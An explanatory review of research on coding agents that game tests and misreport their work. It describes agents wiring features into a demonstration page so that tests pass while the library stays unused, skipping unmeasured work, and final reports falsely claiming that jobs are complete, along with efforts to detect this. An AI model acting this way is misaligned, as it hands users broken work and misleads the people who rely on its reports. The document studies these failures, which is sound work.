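In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents far more room for output than a single chat answer allows. They used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent received a working data table written with React, a tool for building web pages, and had to recreate it as a reusable library for a different tool, Angular. The researchers then ran 222 tests, each comparing one behaviour of the new table with the original.

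In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests. They were instructed to check their work against the original and to stop when they believed it was complete and correct. They stopped with 148 to 189 behaviours working. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. One agent never ran them and reached 161. The other 11 reached 221 or 222.

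No run hit a token or time limit, and every agent ended its own session, so limits cannot explain the 33 to 74 missing behaviours in the runs without tests. Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because the same models produced almost all the behaviours once they could see which tests failed. The agents seem to have stopped because their own checks were too narrow. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its tests of smaller pieces of code were enough.

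Access to the tests created a different gap. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one of four main features, such as sorting or resizing columns, worked only because the agent had written it directly into that page, while the library's own version was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one GPT-5.5 run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed after the same change.

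When Claude had access to the tests, it also left out things they did not measure. In every run without the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own and the file needed to publish the library. It wrote neither in any of its six runs with access to the tests, even when the library worked properly.

Gaps in whatever the tests do not cover are what one would expect if training had rewarded passing tests. But the researchers did not examine training, and they studied only one task, with three runs for each model and condition. They held the task description and reasoning effort constant, so pressure to keep output short during use cannot explain the difference between conditions. Whether training applied such pressure is unknown, but it would be an especially poor explanation for the 12 cases in which an agent wrote a feature in the library and then wrote it again in the demonstration page,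 since this made the output longer.

### False claims that the work is finished

Users who give an agent a long job often rely on its final report, so a false report can hide missing work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure also includes wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations, so it is not the rate of unfinished work.

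In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported, the most common error was overstating how complete the work was (110 claims). In one case, a user wanted a page to offer a drop-down list of domains. The agent changed one form, and the program built successfully. The agent then reported "All changes are in place", although the page's other controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

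This kind of shortcut does not necessarily save tokens. In the cases where Yang and colleagues could count output tokens, dealing with the problem took a median of about 5,300 more. The sessions took place under ordinary working conditions, and they did not examine length pressure, so its role is unknown.

Reviewers can also miss false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, each report and the record of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 87% when given detailed guidance on the kinds of error to look for. If a developer scored training attempts with a judge that missed so many false claims, unfinished work could earn a high reward with or without a length penalty.

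Reports of incomplete work can be accurate. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents, and compared their final reports with records of what had happened. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. Admissions of unfinished work were therefore more reliable than claims of success, but the comparison gives no information about length pressure.

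The records may not show why an agent made a false claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a user who asked an agent to recheck every part of a task. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the user immediately got an error because a database column was missing. The researchers recorded the cause as "Cannot Determine", so it is also unknown whether length pressure contributed.

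Anthropic has begun to test for related problems before releasing its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes evaluations called "lazy investigation" and "code summary honesty", and reports that the model was much less likely than earlier ones to leave flawed code unreported. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also includes the lazy investigation test. According to the blog post *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), Anthropic built one test because Opus 4.5 and 4.7 often took shortcuts when investigating bugs, for example by seeing a function called `check_permission` and assuming that the permission check was fine. The test uses misleading code, such as a function that silently limits a value, with no mention of the limit in its variable names or documentation.

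Anthropic's models appear to have become much more honest in their code summaries. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing a later Anthropic system card, reports dishonest summary rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. But a model can describe code honestly and still leave a job unfinished. The two models also differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show whether a change in length pressure contributed to the improvement.
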